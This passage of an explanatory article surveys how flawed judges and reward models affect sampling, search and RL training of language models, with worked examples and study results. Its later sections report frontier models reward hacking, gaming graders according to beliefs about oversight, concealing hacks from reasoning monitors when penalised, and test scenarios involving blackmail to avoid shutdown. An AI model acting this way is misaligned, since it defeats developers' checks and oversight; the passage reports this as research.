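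Errors can also remove all the benefit of guidance. In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the reward favours ones, and a correctly steered generator would write them 73% of the time. The judge's values are all within a factor of two of the truth, but they lag one step behind, so they don't depend on the digit being chosen. The generator therefore still writes ones only half the time.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the chance of failure when the aim is only to avoid a bad step. If the chance of choosing a bad step is at most ε at each point, the chance of failure over L steps is at most L · ε, even if the errors depend on one another. Like the bound N · e for choosing among N samples, this guarantees nothing once L · ε reaches 1. The error rate must also hold for the unfinished answers that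 the search reaches, which may differ from those a developer used to test the judge.

Errors grow with length in the three-letter example because the judge's values are inconsistent. A string's value should equal the average value of its possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities. But for a string ending in b, that average is 5% higher than the string's own value. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if a judge's values are always consistent in this way, the total error depends only on how far they are from the true values, not on the number of steps. A developer can guarantee consistency by training a second generator and calculating the values from the ratio of its probabilities to the original generator's. Training a judge to predict values directly doesn't guarantee consistency.

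### Going back as well as forward

Computer scientists met the same problem in the 1980s while studying how to sample solutions to a problem such as SAT so that each solution is equally likely to be picked. If every assignment is equally likely, the value of a partial assignment is the share of its completions that satisfy the formula, so computing the value amounts to counting solutions. With exact counts, a sampler can choose one variable at a time and still pick every solution with equal probability. With approximate counts, errors build up as more variables are set. In 1989, Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum addressed this with a sampler that takes a random walk and sometimes undoes its last choice.

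Rohatgi and colleagues extend this walk to language models, whose outputs aren't equally likely, and call the result VGB, for value-guided sampling with backtracking. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. With probability one half, do nothing this turn. (This is a technical device that makes the walk settle down.)
3. Otherwise, give each possible move a weight. The weight for deleting the last step is the judge's value for the current answer. The weight for adding a particular step is the generator's probability for that step times the judge's value for the extended answer.
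4. Choose a move at random in proportion to the weights.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of turns. If the answer is finished at that point, return it. If not, start again.

With exact values, the weights for moving forward add up to the weight for moving back, so the walk goes in each direction equally often and takes on the order of H² moves to write an answer of H steps. Moving back helps when the values are wrong. If the judge overvalues strings ending in a by 10%, the walk still adds an a too often. But after an a, the backward weight is 1.10 and the total forward weight is 1.05, so the walk deletes the letter 51.2% of the time. After a b, the weights are 1.00 and 1.05, so it deletes the letter only 48.8% of the time.

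The two effects cancel exactly. In the long run, the walk moves from an answer to its extension as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to the generator's probability of the extended answer times the judge's value for it. A finished answer links only to the answer without its last step, so how often the walk visits it depends on the judge's verdict on that finished answer. The judge's errors on unfinished answers affect only how long the walk takes.

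An exact final check, such as substituting an assignment into a formula, removes the bias. With such a check, VGB can get arbitrarily close to the output of a perfect filter if every value for an unfinished answer is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. The number of moves grows with H² · (1 + ε)^4, ignoring logarithmic factors. A judge that is wrong by a factor of two everywhere makes this bound 16 times larger but doesn't make the answers worse. The walk must restart if it stops at an unfinished answer, and the number of restarts is roughly proportional to H. The total is therefore around H³ moves, which a small modification reduces to H². Without an exact final check, the error in the last verdict remains, but it doesn't grow with the length of the answer.

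### Accurate on average, but over which answers?

It is hard to guarantee that a trained judge will be accurate on every unfinished answer. Developers usually train a value function by having the generator write many answers, recording which ones succeed, and fitting a model to predict success from the first part of each answer. The model tends to be accurate on average over the kinds of answers the generator usually writes.

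Rohatgi and colleagues have a weaker guarantee for judges that are accurate only on average, where the average is over the beginnings of answers that a perfectly steered generator would produce. Both the ratio of judged to true value and its inverse must average at most 1 + ε. The guarantee doesn't require an exact final check. However, the number of moves in the proof grows with H^5, and the guarantee only limits how rare VGB can make most good answers. For all but a share δ of the perfectly steered outputs, the probability under VGB is at least δ / (48H(1 + ε)²) of what it should be. With 100 steps, a 10% error and δ = 0.1, an answer covered by the guarantee could still be about 58,000 times rarer than it should be. Users can make up for this by drawing many samples and checking them. This factor grows only in proportion to H, far more slowly than the number of samples that filtering finished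 answers can require.

Accuracy on the base distribution isn't enough, however high it is. The proof is a construction similar to the hidden password. Suppose the generator writes 40 binary digits by flipping coins, and only strings that start with 20 zeros have any reward. About a million strings do. One of them, the secret, has a reward of about 1, and the others have a reward of about one millionth each. A sampler that produces strings in proportion to their reward should return the secret half the time.

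The judge is exact for the first 20 digits. After 20 zeros, it gives every continuation the same tiny value, so it undervalues the finished secret string by a factor of about a million. The generator writes 20 zeros only once in a million attempts. Averaged over the generator's outputs, the ratio of true to judged value differs from 1 by about one part in a million, so the judge would pass any realistic test on typical outputs. But its values contain no information about the secret. For some choice of secret, any algorithm that relies on this judge has at most a one-in-a-million chance of returning it, however long the algorithm runs. An exact final check would let the algorithm recognise the secret, but it would still have to try the possible endings one by one.

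The steering causes this failure. The judge correctly leads the generator to the 20 zeros, where the judge's errors are enormous and its test results are irrelevant. Huang and colleagues found that a small average squared error on the base distribution can be enough for choosing among finished answers. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it isn't enough for steering over many steps, even if the error is also small on the perfectly steered outputs.

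### Backtracking in experiments

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on strings of two kinds of brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. They trained a small language model on such strings, then gave it an unusual beginning that it could rarely complete correctly. They trained a value function on 10,000 of the model's attempts. The table shows the results for 3,000 completions by each method, without an exact final check.

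| Method | Correct | Different correct strings | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Steering without backtracking | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Highest-valued of 8 tokens at each step | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Highest-valued of 32 tokens at each step | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB, with fewer changes of direction | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Choosing the highest-valued of eight tokens gave the highest accuracy, so a user who needs only one correct string has no reason to use VGB here. With 32 candidates, this method was less accurate, and its correct answers were all the same string. VGB kept the variety and most of the accuracy, but took about 23 times as many steps as steering without backtracking. A variant that reverses direction less often took about five times as many, but in a separate test its mix of outputs was further from a perfect filter's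 than standard VGB's was.

The saving over filtering was modest. On 12 difficult beginnings with an exact final check, VGB used fewer steps than filtering on ten, and at best about half as many. These completions have only 17 tokens, which is too short for the exponential advantage to matter. The results also depended on the judge's inputs. When a model wrote Python test cases, VGB was more accurate than plain steering if the value function used features from all the tokens written so far, but not if it used only those of the last token.

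Botta and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler form of backtracking. After each token, a judge estimates whether the text so far contains an error. If an error is likely, the program deletes the last few tokens, replaces them with the generator's most probable tokens, and continues. It can do this only a limited number of times.

One experiment started from partial strings after which a bracket-writing model had made a mistake. When the model continued from the same point, 33% of its completions were correct. Deleting the last token before continuing raised this to 37%, and deleting the last eight raised it to 79%, so the problem often began well before the visible mistake. A very simple judge, trained on only 792 strings, could decide when to delete tokens. With up to four deletions of six tokens each, 92% of the completions were correct. On 10,000 new prompts of an unusual kind, four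 deletions of four tokens each reduced the number of errors from 462 to 200. When the model already avoided improbable tokens, errors fell less, from 240 to 179.

The evidence from a real programming model is weaker. Botta and colleagues asked CodeLlama, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for 800 test cases and measured what share were distinct and correct. Backtracking raised the share from 66.0% to 71.4%, but the standard error of the lower figure is 4.2 points, so the difference could be chance. Even with a flawless judge, the share was only 71.9%, which suggests that the generator was the limiting factor. When backtracking deleted ten tokens at a time instead of four, the share fell to 62.2%.

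### Process reward models in mathematics

Most practical work on stepwise guidance is in mathematics. The judge is usually a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and the search keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions. This method is closer to the greedy and beam searches above than to VGB, and its results have often been disappointing.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares guided search with plain repeated sampling. In one test, search guided by a process reward model performed over 20% better with a single sample, but its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew. In another, plain sampling overtook search guided by a value model at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. Guidance did worst on hard problems, where it would be most useful. A guided search that wrongly discards a good beginning loses every solution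 that could have followed from it, while plain sampling keeps exploring different solutions.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how this happens. A greedy search fails as soon as one dead end scores higher than every partial solution that can still succeed. Suppose there is one such partial solution, which should score two points higher than any dead end, and the judge adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. Against a single dead end, the good solution loses 8% of the time. Against 15, it loses about 40% of the time, because it loses if any one of them scores higher. Keeping several partial solutions helps, since the search then fails only if several errors occur together, but it doesn't remove the problem.

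Their remedy changes how the search selects partial solutions and leaves the judge as it is. Since the scores are uncertain, the search keeps a set of partial solutions that score well but differ from one another. This improved guided search by 17 to 35% on average and gave the best result in 14 of 16 settings.

The analysis assumes that a judge's errors get smaller as the solution nears its end. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite for a process reward model from the Qwen series, whose scores became less reliable deeper into a solution. On 23 mathematical problems, none of the guided searches beat best-of-n, although they used more compute. The study attributes this to the unreliable scores for intermediate steps, which best-of-n does not use.

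How a judge is trained affects how well it selects answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a training method and tests the resulting judge in best-of-n selection on MATH-500. The judge had the highest average accuracy across six generators, slightly outperforming a Qwen judge trained on much more step-by-step data. A judge trained on automatically guessed step labels did much worse.

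Judging partial answers can also work better than judging finished ones. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) uses a larger language model with no reward training to choose among short chunks while a smaller model is still writing. On average across five mathematics benchmarks, this came within 1.5 percentage points of search guided by a 72-billion-parameter process reward model. When the larger model instead scored finished answers by the likelihood it assigned them, the result was often worse than a majority vote, and in one case accuracy fell from 55.8% to 52.6% as the number of samples grew.

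## Training or evolving a generator against a judge

Filtering, best-of-n and stepwise guidance leave the generator unchanged, so a user who finds a flaw in the judge only has to replace the judge. Training changes the generator's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so whatever it learned from a flawed judge remains after the judge is replaced. Each round of training also starts from the generator that the previous round produced, so the base distribution moves towards whatever the judge accepts.

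Best-of-n makes an output at most n times as likely, but training can keep raising an output's probability until it reaches 1. If each round doubles the probability of a wrong answer that started at one in a million, that answer makes up about 3% of all outputs after 15 rounds.

### One round of training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program such as a test suite gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm:

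1. Draw a group of answers to the same task.
2. Let the judge give each answer a 1 or a 0.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Adjust the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the generator writes eight programs for the list task and the tests accept two. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted program has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one has −0.58. If one of the accepted programs is the faulty one that returns an unordered set, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct program. If the tests accept all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the task.

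### How a rare false accept grows

A false accept is easy to follow over many rounds in a simpler kind of training. In each round, the judge accepts some of the generator's answers, and the generator learns to imitate exactly those. Each round therefore multiplies the share of each type of answer by the judge's acceptance rate for that type, divided by the overall acceptance rate.

Suppose that at the start, 30% of the generator's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Another 69.9% are ordinary wrong answers, and the judge accepts 5% of those. The remaining 0.1% are wrong answers with a feature that makes the judge always accept them.

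| Rounds completed | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Wrong but always accepted | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 31% |
| 1 | 88.3% | 11.4% | 0.3% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.04% | 0.5% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 0% | 0.9% | 90.1% |
| 30 | 92.7% | 0% | 7.3% | 90.7% |
| 50 | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

True quality peaks after three rounds and then declines, at first too slowly to notice. A developer who watched only the last column would see steady improvement throughout.

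The judge's false rejects also matter here. If it accepted every correct answer, correct answers and the always-accepted wrong ones would grow at the same rate, and the wrong ones would level off at 0.3%. But on a hard task where only 0.01% of answers were correct at the start, the always-accepted wrong ones would outnumber the correct ones ten to one, and even with that judge, training would end with 91% of answers wrong. A real generator uses the same weights for every task, so it may also carry over what it learned on hard tasks to easy ones.

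### What random errors do in theory

Rad and colleagues work out what GRPO does if the true-accept rate t and the false-accept rate f stay fixed. Let s be the judge's overall acceptance rate and σ = √(s(1 − s)) the standard deviation of the rewards. A correct answer's average advantage is (t − s)/σ and a wrong answer's is (f − s)/σ. The difference is (t − f)/σ, so the direction of learning depends only on the sign of Youden's index, t − f. With p for the generator's success rate and η for the size of the updates, their simplest model gives

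change in p per round ≈ η · (t − f)/σ · p²(1 − p)².

If the index is positive, the success rate rises towards 100%. If it is zero, the success rate drifts, and if it is negative, the success rate falls towards 0%. As long as the index stays positive, the judge's errors only slow learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that an index of 0.5 roughly doubles the training time. The factor p²(1 − p)² is zero when a generator never succeeds at a task, so the generator can't learn that task this way.

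The simplified training can raise the share of correct answers much more than filtering can. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, a filter multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 19 once. The training does so in every round, so the share of correct answers rises from 1% to 16%, then 78%, then 99%. But this works only if the judge still has just a 5% chance of accepting a kind of wrong answer that it has accepted before.

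That assumption does not hold in the table, where the judge's index starts at 0.85. As the ordinary wrong answers disappear, the wrong answers that the judge always accepts make up a growing share of those left, and after three rounds the false-accept rate has risen from 5% to 92%. The index is then slightly negative, and the share of correct answers starts to fall. The equation still gives the right direction at each moment, but you can no longer predict the outcome from the initial error rates.

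### How much random error training tolerates

When the judge's errors are random, experiments mostly agree with the theory. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and reversed some of the tests' verdicts at random. Accuracy rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, adds that false accepts did more harm than false rejects in this experiment. At an index of 0.3, the final score was 14.6 with mostly false accepts and 16.0 with mostly false rejects, compared with 20.8 without errors.

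Ang Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. Its MATH-500 score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. When they reversed the rewards for 50% of the questions, which makes the index zero, the model didn't learn. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, although the index was still 0.4.

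Losses were larger in other experiments. In one set, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. These runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, which changes the theory. With a penalty of β times the divergence, the best generator multiplies the original odds of a correct answer by e^((t − f)/β), where t − f is the judge's index. If β = 0.1 and the generator starts at a 1% success rate, it can reach 99.6% with a perfect judge but only 17% with a judge whose index is 0.3. More training can't close this gap, because the penalty balances the weaker reward.

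The evidence for high tolerance also has a weakness. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have another source, and researchers disagree about what it is. The model may have seen the problems before, since it could reconstruct 55% of them from their first 60%, while a Llama model could reconstruct only 4%. The training algorithm may also amplify habits the model already had. Lv and colleagues used a related model and the same problems, so part of the tolerance they found could have the same cause. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a generator, and 44 of them used a Qwen model.

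### Errors that a generator can learn

Random errors do little harm because they give the generator nothing to learn. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers by chance, every kind of wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.05, so producing one kind rather than another doesn't increase the reward. But a systematic error favours answers with a particular feature, so a generator can get more reward by producing that feature more often.

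*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error. The researchers trained two small models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums of long decimal numbers, where a program can always determine the right result. With a perfect judge, the models improved from about 20% to 90%. The researchers then built specific errors into the judge.

Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly just slowed training, as did systematic false rejects, even extreme ones. When the judge rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. As with filtering, the generator can recover from a false reject by finding another correct answer that the judge accepts, unless the judge rejects everything in some area.

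Systematic false accepts had worse effects. A judge that accepted roughly right answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. With nearly every answer earning the full reward, the models stopped improving.

In another test, the judge accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was typical of polite openings, the 7-billion-parameter model added it to otherwise normal solutions, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was associated with programming, the model started writing code it couldn't run and made up the results. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a perfect judge.

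Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what else comes with the word. They define a pattern's conditional advantage as the average advantage, by the true standard, of the answers that contain it. It is positive if those answers are better than average. They repeated the test with many three-word phrases, and the outcome depended on this measure and on how common the phrase was at the start:

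| | Answers with the phrase are better than average | Answers with the phrase are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare at the start | The phrase spreads and accuracy levels off too low | The phrase mostly dies out |

The lower right cell differs from the invented example, where a rare type of wrong answer took over, because the judge in these experiments accepted every correct answer. A rare bad pattern therefore had no advantage over good answers. Such a pattern may also be too rare to matter, since with 256 answers per round, one that occurs once in 10,000 answers will be absent from most rounds.

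The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training ended. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues restricted the judge that accepted roughly right answers to those on one side of the correct result. This halved the range of errors it accepted, yet training ended worse, presumably because the reward now pushed the model consistently in one direction.

Occasional access to a perfect judge helped in some cases. Using it in one step out of ten was enough to delay progress where it would otherwise have plateaued, but the researchers had to use it in every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, most models kept producing the pattern that the flawed judge rewarded, though they also reasoned correctly.

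### Errors in real judges

The errors in these experiments were artificial, and a real judge's errors may be easier or harder to find. Gupta and Joshi describe both cases. In one study, the original tests for the MBPP programming tasks let some wrong programs through during training. The training reward rose by an extra 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.2 points, and the false accepts did not multiply over 800 steps. A generator apparently can't always learn to exploit ordinary incomplete tests like these.

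Language models have done worse as judges. In one experiment on mathematics, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed within about 170 steps, most of them into worthless outputs that the judge accepted. In another, 94% of the outputs became the same empty phrase. A medical judge that scored answers against a list of criteria failed more gradually. Among the criteria it newly credited during training, the share it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%.

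A generator can be its own judge if the reward goes to answers that agree with the majority of its samples. This works well at first. In one case, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the wrong answers were scattered and rarely matched a wrong majority. As training makes the answers more alike, wrong answers match a wrong majority more often. In one long run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

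### Evolving programs instead of weights

Evolutionary search changes the base distribution without training the language model. The model proposes edits to a program, a judge scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for the next proposals. The distribution changes because the model's output depends on the programs it is given to improve.

Suppose a good program needs 20 improvements, and each proposal has a 10% chance of making the next one. If the judge can detect every improvement, a search that keeps each one needs about 200 proposals on average. A generator that had to make all 20 at once would need about 10^20 attempts. The same arithmetic applies to flaws in the scoring program, so evolution can reach a flaw through small steps even when no practical best-of-n search would find it.

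Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this type. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner used it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It suits problems where the aim is to construct an object with good numerical properties, such as one that satisfies an inequality with the best possible constant. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best constructions known and improved on several. The improvements included new bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction.

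AlphaEvolve also exploited scoring programs that were too loose. Suppose an inequality has to hold for every number between 0 and 1, but the scoring program tests only 1,000 of them. A construction that violates the inequality between the tested points can then score higher than any valid one. HumanEval's tests for the list task have the same weakness, but evolutionary search keeps favoring constructions that exploit it.

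Such a failure is usually easier to repair than one in training. The search returns an explicit construction, which a mathematician can check with a stricter program or a proof. If the construction is invalid, the mathematician can tighten the scoring program and rerun the search with the same language model. After training, there may be no single output to check, because the flaw has affected the generator's behaviour as a whole.

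### Reward hacking in frontier models

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents it in models from several companies. In METR's own tasks, the models exploited bugs in the scoring code or interfered with the task's setup. When asked about this behavior, they identified it as something the user did not want. METR observed finished models, so its cases show what the models had learned to do but not which training rewards led to it.

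In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about possible hacks and then trained it on real programming tasks with known weaknesses. The model learned to exploit them, and under some conditions it also behaved deceptively or attempted sabotage in other settings. If this happens more widely, false accepts in programming tasks can lead to harmful behavior outside programming.

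Telling a model not to cheat may not stop it from cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a test in which a model hacked the reward in 80% of runs. When the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it hacked the reward in 95% of runs.

MIRI also recounts a harmless case, which OpenAI published in April 2026. One of OpenAI's reward models gave slightly higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar mischievous creatures. Models trained with that reward model learned to mention such creatures, and OpenAI then used those models' outputs to train further models. Several generations ended up mentioning the creatures excessively. Nobody had to search for this error, and a reviewer checking individual answers would hardly have counted a mention of goblins as a mistake.

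More serious habits can spread the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models were first trained on other models' solutions, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models that had not seen those solutions also learned to hack, but their performance only levelled off.

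Some newer models adapt their behaviour to what they believe about the judge. According to *why do models task game*, whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploits a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, how capable it thinks the grader is, and whether it gets points for partial success. Developers who measure the false-accept rate in an obvious test may therefore underestimate it for cases where the model expects less scrutiny.

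### Training against the warning signs

Many developers read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it is taking shortcuts. They could also use this information in training, by penalising the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effects in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

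During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all hacks. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the earlier drop.

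This is one small run, and at its end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. But the result is what one would expect, because a model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and the judge cannot tell these apart. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

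A test can stop being a useful warning sign even when the judge makes no obvious mistakes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used an Anthropic test that places a model in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas, had a language model filter out every response in which the model misbehaved, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the rest.

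Training on about 10,000 such responses reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced it to 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

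Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training data that looked quite different from the test. In these conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. With about 3 million tokens of them, the model did as well on the test as with 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it did better in the broader audit.

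## What a judge's test accuracy says about the outputs it selects

In the training experiments, a judge's initial error rate poorly predicted how training ended. Developers still have to choose a judge before they start, and most compare judges' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers whose quality is already known. This comparison helps only if judges with higher scores also select better outputs.

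### Benchmark scores and later results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this for both best-of-n and training. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. For most prompts, a judge scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and succeeds if the right one gets the highest score, so guessing gives 25%. The best judge reached 84% overall, but 66% on prompts with an exact constraint, such as answering without the letter "u".

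For best-of-n, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard test sets, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its selections was 0.87. That is high, but a high correlation is easier to get when the reward models range from poor to excellent, as these did, and it doesn't show that the benchmark can separate two good judges. Sixteen samples also test the top of the score range only lightly, since just 15% of the selected answers come from the top 1% of outputs.

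Benchmark scores predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same model against 17 reward models with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. The lowest-scoring judges gave somewhat worse results, but judges with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models. The exceptions were judges built from a different base model than the generator, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores but still often failed to improve the generator. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good judge's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the judge.

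Studies from 2024 had already found mixed results. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models with higher benchmark scores also did better at best-of-n on code and mathematics. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a generator against a model of people's preferences. Among the top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the trained generators. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites another 2024 experiment in which judges of similar accuracy produced generators of markedly different quality.

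These numbers come from old models, and findings of this type don't last long. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims on 20 models. Of the ten about language models as judges, reviewers and raters, only three held up or grew stronger. One that grew stronger was the finding that judges prefer their own outputs.

A more recent result suggests that a benchmark should also check why a judge reaches its verdict. *R-Align* (2026) studies judges that write an explanation before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, their verdicts were 73 to 76% accurate, but this accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the generators trained against them. A score that also reflected whether the explanation was sound had a correlation of 0.95. A judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, may well pick a wrong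 one for the same reason later.

### Judges that rank well but teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the gap between accuracy and training results. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct. One judge scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank every pair correctly, but with the second judge a correct answer scores only 0.01 above the average instead of 0.5, so each training update is 50 times weaker.

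Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which is the variance of a judge's scores over the answers the generator produces for a prompt. Multiplying all of a judge's scores by 50 would raise the variance, so they first put all judges on a common scale. A judge can still have a low variance on that scale. For example, if it uses most of the scale to separate fluent text from gibberish, it will give similar scores to the answers of a generator that always writes fluently.

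The time needed to raise average quality by a given amount is provably at least proportional to the variance of the judge's scores across the generator's outputs, raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Training with a judge that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can therefore be arbitrarily slow if its scores are close together, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good output far above the rest.

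The generator in the main experiment was a model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong reward model served as the true standard, as in Gao and colleagues' work. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the generator's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
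| True standard, with its scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True standard | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed judge improved the generator much more slowly than less accurate judges did. During the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect judges worked better than the true standard. With longer training, quality under the imperfect judges levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

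After one pass, the correlation between a judge's reward variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83. Averaging variance with accuracy raised it to 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, but the comparison included a perfect ranker that the researchers built to have low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary judges.

The size of the effect also depends on the training algorithm. These runs used one that doesn't rescale rewards within a group of answers. GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation, which should cancel out any uniform shrinking of the differences between them.

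The first two rows of the table show a more common problem. A developer with only the public dataset would choose the second judge, which is worse on the answers it will have to score. Training generators with judges of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. In a further test with four public reward models, the best judge varied from one generator to another, so no single ranking of judges can be right for every generator.

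Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a judge that ranks perfectly is always the best choice, whatever its variance. This is probably one reason benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts training results.

### Errors that help

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors in a judge speed up training. Suppose a generator gives a bad answer 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, and their true values are 0, 0.5 and 1. In the simplest version of their model, the training push on each answer is its probability times its advantage over the average:

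| Answer | Push with true scores | Push if the judge scores the mediocre answer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | −0.110 | −0.007 |
| Mediocre | +0.102 | −0.003 |
| Excellent | +0.008 | +0.010 |

When trained on true scores, the generator learns the mediocre answer first. The excellent answer then becomes even rarer, and Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall at this stage for an arbitrarily long time. The judge that undervalues the mediocre answer prevents this stall.

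The paper also proves that errors on very unlikely answers have little effect, but only for a limited training time. The longer that time, the more unlikely the answers must be, with the probability threshold shrinking exponentially. This fits the earlier example, in which a wrong answer that started at 0.1% took more than 50 rounds to become the majority.

Shang and colleagues weighted a judge's ranking errors by how much harm the theory predicts they will do. The weighted scores usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but their correlation with those results was still weak in some cases.

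### Accuracy within one problem

Best-of-n compares answers to the same problem, while many accuracy figures pool answers to different problems. Suppose a generator succeeds 90% of the time on an easy problem and 10% of the time on a hard one. A judge that recognises only which problem is easy, and gives all answers to it a high score, classifies 90% of answers correctly. Within either problem it gives every answer the same score, so best-of-n with this judge is no better than picking at random. (The judge would still be useful for deciding which problems to hand to a person.)

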